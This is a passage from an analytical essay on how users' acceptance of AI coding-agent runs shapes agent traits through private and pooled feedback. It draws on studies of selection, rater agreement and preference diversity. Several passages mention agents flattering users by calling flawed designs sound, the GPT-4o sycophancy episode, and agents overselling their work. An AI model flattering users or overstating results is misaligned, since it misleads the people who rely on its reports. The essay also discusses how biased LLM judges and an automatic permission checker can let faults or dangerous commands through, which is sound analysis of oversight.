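| 3 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 0.25% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 13.4% | 0.06% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 54% | 0.002% | 27% |

The average across the private setups rises because the share can fall by at most 2 points among users who dislike tidying but can rise by up to 98 points among those who like it.

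By the fifth round, almost all the tidying happens in the setups of users who like it. Pooling everyone's logs at that point would give an acceptance ratio of nearly 1.5. Users in general would seem to want the tidying, although half of them had got rid of it.

The balance in the shared pool is also fragile. If users who like tidying give twice as much feedback as the others, the pooled ratio becomes 1.17 and the share reaches 4.2 per cent after five rounds. People who leave ratings aren't a random sample of users, so their feedback would balance exactly only by coincidence.

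Often only one person's preferences determine whether an agent's work is accepted. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. The same account had submitted and merged 77.5 per cent of the accepted pull requests written by agents, compared with 57.6 per cent of those written by people.

### Different ways of working

Users work with agents in very different ways, but most available figures describe usage rather than selection. Baumann and colleagues sorted the SWE-chat sessions by who wrote the committed code. The agent wrote more than 99 per cent of it in 41.1 per cent of sessions, which they call vibe coding. People and the agent shared the writing in 33.9 per cent of sessions, and people wrote all the code in the other 25.0 per cent.

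These shares measure usage rather than selection. Some people who wrote all the code in a session may have rejected the agent's attempts, but others only wanted it to explain code or handle version control. Pushback is a closer measure of selection, and its rate was about the same in all three modes, but people who object equally often may be objecting to different things.

Baumann and colleagues also used a language model to classify how the user behaved in each session. "Expert nitpickers" make precise corrections towards a stable goal, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" revise the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common type, even in vibe coding. A user's type may affect what they reject, since a nitpicker will probably catch faults that a vague requester lets through. But the classification doesn't measure how acceptance changes with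 any particular trait.

In their June 2026 study of 3.2 million GitHub Copilot users, Liu and colleagues collected only usage data, not prompts, outputs or code. They identified five types of user from 13.5 million sampled sessions. The median chat-only user, who asked questions without having the agent use any tools, consumed 23,000 tokens per turn. The median "deep-loop" user, whose agent ran long chains of steps, consumed 1.1 million, about fifty times as many. Some of this gap exists because token use helped define the groups. The researchers also had a record of cancelled turns, which would be closer to selection than token use is, but their comparison of user types doesn't include it.

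The Copilot data show how unevenly users might contribute to a shared pool. The median "coder", who had the agent read, edit and run code, had 50 turns in the week. The other groups' medians ranged from 2 to 7. Coders made up 30 per cent of users. If each group's average equalled its median, they would have supplied about four fifths of the turns, and a company that learned from every reaction would learn mostly from them.

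Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A language model rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript. Novices had hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, but it measures how sessions turned out rather than what users would have accepted.

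The closest measure of selection in that study is how often users abandoned sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 per cent and everyone else 5 to 7 per cent. A session counted as abandoned only if it failed and produced no code, so the measure excludes users who rejected finished code after looking at it. Anthropic says it can't see whether people later used or discarded the code from a session.

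Two users who both want success with little effort could reasonably settle on different models if they work in different ways. Kim and colleagues also used their simulated users to compare five models on 58 recorded tasks, again scoring success and the user's effort. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the session, but fourth on tasks where some did. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ranks were the reverse. The groups had only 35 and 23 tasks, each run once per model, so the exact ranks may be partly luck.

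### How far people agree about results

How often people agree about an agent's work depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, human raters marked the work against explicit pass/fail criteria and agreed 99.8 per cent of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared whole pieces of work from their own occupation, taking over an hour per comparison on average, and agreed 71 per cent of the time. Users rarely write out criteria before looking at a result, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often their choices would agree.

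With two options and no ties, we would expect 71 per cent agreement if, in each pair, about 82 per cent of experts preferred the same option. A majority that large would clearly favour one option in a shared pool. The other 18 per cent would weaken selection for it there, and could select for the opposite option in their private setups.

People agree less closely when they give scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two human graders' scores for an AI answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7 per cent of the time. In *TO-Agents* (2026), four people scored structural designs produced by agents. On one set, pairs of reviewers gave identical scores 40 to 66 per cent of the time and scores within one point of each other 84 to 96 per cent of the time.

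Some of this disagreement wouldn't affect selection, because a user who is stricter about everything still accepts the same mix of runs. Two of the SWE-chat researchers scored 90 sessions for success. Their rankings matched fairly well (a correlation of 0.76), but their scores matched less well (0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). So their thresholds for accepting work would differ more than their views of which session went better.

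Preferences between chatbots vary somewhat by age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once and compare them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places, so the groups mostly agreed. But the gap could be larger for individual models. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over.

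Participants called 65 per cent of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 per cent a tie overall. In most comparisons, they evidently saw no difference in trustworthiness and chose for some other reason. Users who judge agents the same way would select only weakly for trustworthiness, however much they cared about it.

Votes grouped by language seem to show sharper conflicts. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing models, by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups would prefer opposite models 42 to 47 per cent of the time. The most disputed pair was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Users who wrote prompts in English preferred Opus, while those who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Gemini.

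That comparison uses 54 English votes and 32 others, only five of them Chinese. Even if no group had any real preference, English voters would favor one model and voters in each of the other three languages would favor the other in about one pair in eight by chance. The study compared 23 models, or 253 possible pairs, so some striking reversals were almost inevitable. The pooled ranking may well hide real disagreements between language groups, but these five pairs are poor evidence of how common such disagreements are.

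Demographic groups can also choose similarly even when people within each group disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in a range of scenarios, and every demographic group was about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests, and found wide differences within each country. The researchers had selected some of the answers to express opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones.

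The same study found that models rarely offer people such a choice. When the researchers sampled four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, averaged across models. Users with opposite preferences may therefore select alike because the available runs are so similar. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. Parallel runs of a coding agent are also independent samples, so a user who wants alternatives may do better to ask for four different approaches than to run the same request four times.

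### What most users seem to favour

Even when users want opposite things, their combined choices can favour agents that agree with the user. Suppose half the users want a bug fixed by rewriting the code and half want a small patch. Each accepts 90 per cent of runs that take her preferred approach and 30 per cent of runs that take the other. An agent that always rewrites or always patches has an acceptance rate of 60 per cent, while one that works out what each user wants and does it has a rate of 90 per cent. This serves users well when the choice is a matter of taste, but for the same reason users' choices also favour an agent that tells every user her design is sound, whether or not it is.

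There is reasonable evidence that people favour agreement in chat. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are, and favour answers that share their stance. The GPT-4o episode suggests that this preference is common enough to persist when many users' feedback is combined, since approval from a very large user base probably helped make the model more flattering. The evidence for agents is thinner. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, one participant liked an agent that "listened" better than one that kept making its own suggestions, but the first agent may simply have followed instructions. Agreement alone is also less likely to please a user if the agent's program crashes.

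Evidence is mixed on whether users favor work that looks finished. The DSArena users tended to choose analyses with more figures and tables, but software reviewers say they are wary of agents' work even when it passes the tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, given that it had passed the project's automated tests. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when an AI had written it. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The split was closer for added tests, where 81 rated the AI version lower and 39 rated it higher.

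In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners similarly said that independent reasoning mattered more to them than tests or explanations before they approved an AI-written change. Both surveys record what people say they would do, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Reviewers may also be stricter with a colleague's agent than with their own. The same account often submits and merges an agent's work, so a wary second reviewer may never see it.

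Users plausibly share a preference for confident summaries, but the direct evidence again comes from chat. Petrova and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that assertive answers bias people's ratings and that those ratings give too little weight to factual errors. Agents often oversell their work without users objecting, but this shows only that users tolerate confident claims. They might accept a more cautious summary just as readily.

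Users don't consistently choose the faster or cheaper option. Early voting in Windsurf favoured fast agents, while DSArena users usually chose the slower analysis. In SWE-chat, vibe coding took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 when people and the agent shared the writing. It also cost $2.71 instead of $0.92. Yet its share of sessions rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months. Users may accept longer runs to save themselves effort, although they also typed more per committed line when vibe coding. Different tasks could explain part of the gap, and users on a flat subscription may not notice the cost.

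People seem willing to choose a cheaper model once they see it works well enough. Kim and colleagues had 16 users compare replays of their own sessions with three agents, without knowing which was which. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session, and five planned to start with a smaller model in future. The users saw at most three turns from each agent, so they had little chance to notice faults that would have appeared later.

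### One user over time

Private selection works only if a user keeps wanting roughly the same thing. Her choices can then shape her private setup even if no other user shares her tastes.

A user who keeps changing her mind can't do this. Suppose she likes the extra tidying one week and dislikes it the next, so her acceptance ratio alternates between 1.5 and 0.5. The odds of tidying then fall by a quarter every two weeks, because 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75. With perfect inheritance, the share drops from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent in ten weeks. In a shared pool where half the users liked the tidying and half disliked it each week, the share would stay at 2 per cent.

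SWE-chat gives a rough measure of how consistent users are. Baumann and colleagues assigned each user the type that fitted most of her sessions, and that type matched the type of an individual session 74.5 per cent of the time on average. If the average includes the 22 per cent of users with only one session, who match automatically, the figure for the others is about 67 per cent. Labelling errors probably make users look less consistent than they are, since two people who labelled the same sessions agreed on the type only 79 per cent of the time. A user can also give instructions consistently while changing what she accepts.

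One person's expertise also varies. Anthropic rated it separately for each task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. She may miss a skipped check in Rust that she would catch in a familiar language, but her sessions in both languages add to the same set of saved instructions.

People's opinions of agents can also change quickly. In the study with 16 users, 14 ranked the agents differently after the blind comparison than they had predicted, and 10 changed their first choice. Before the comparison, these users could have chosen the same model for months because of its reputation, which would have looked like a steady preference for its work.

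Software judges are much more consistent than people, but consistency doesn't make them right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had a language model judge 2,160 agent runs twice, and the two verdicts were the same 98.2 per cent of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 49 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the type of task and the agent's model. A judge with a stable bias could select for the wrong trait more effectively than a user who keeps changing her mind.

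### Changes that reach everyone at once

Users with different tastes can make similar selections if they rely on the same tool. When Cursor's judge recommended a winner, everyone who followed the recommendation was applying the judge's criteria. Claude Code's automatic permission checker has a similar effect on which commands are approved. Since Anthropic made it the default, it has decided many cases that users used to decide individually, with varying care. This may well be safer on average, but any dangerous command that the checker tends to miss can now get through for all those users.

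The more people use a tool, the more people its defaults affect. Claude Code accounted for 85 per cent of SWE-chat sessions in the April release and 68.8 per cent in September. The logging tool supported Claude Code first, so these figures are weak evidence about the whole market, but the sample did become less dependent on one company's defaults.

Users' habits can also shift together without anyone's taste changing. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20 per cent. People judge a report differently from a bug fix, so a change in the type of work could by itself alter which traits they accept.

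A model update affects both the runs and what users have already selected. Suppose a new model tidies nearby code in 10 per cent of runs instead of 2. Four rounds of private selection would raise the rate about that much for a user who likes tidying, but the update raises it for everyone on the day of release. A user who had stopped the tidying with a carefully worded instruction may find that the instruction works differently with the new model, and have to start again at the same time as everyone else who dislikes tidying. If they all complain that week, their complaints will briefly dominate the pooled feedback, even though users are as evenly divided as before.
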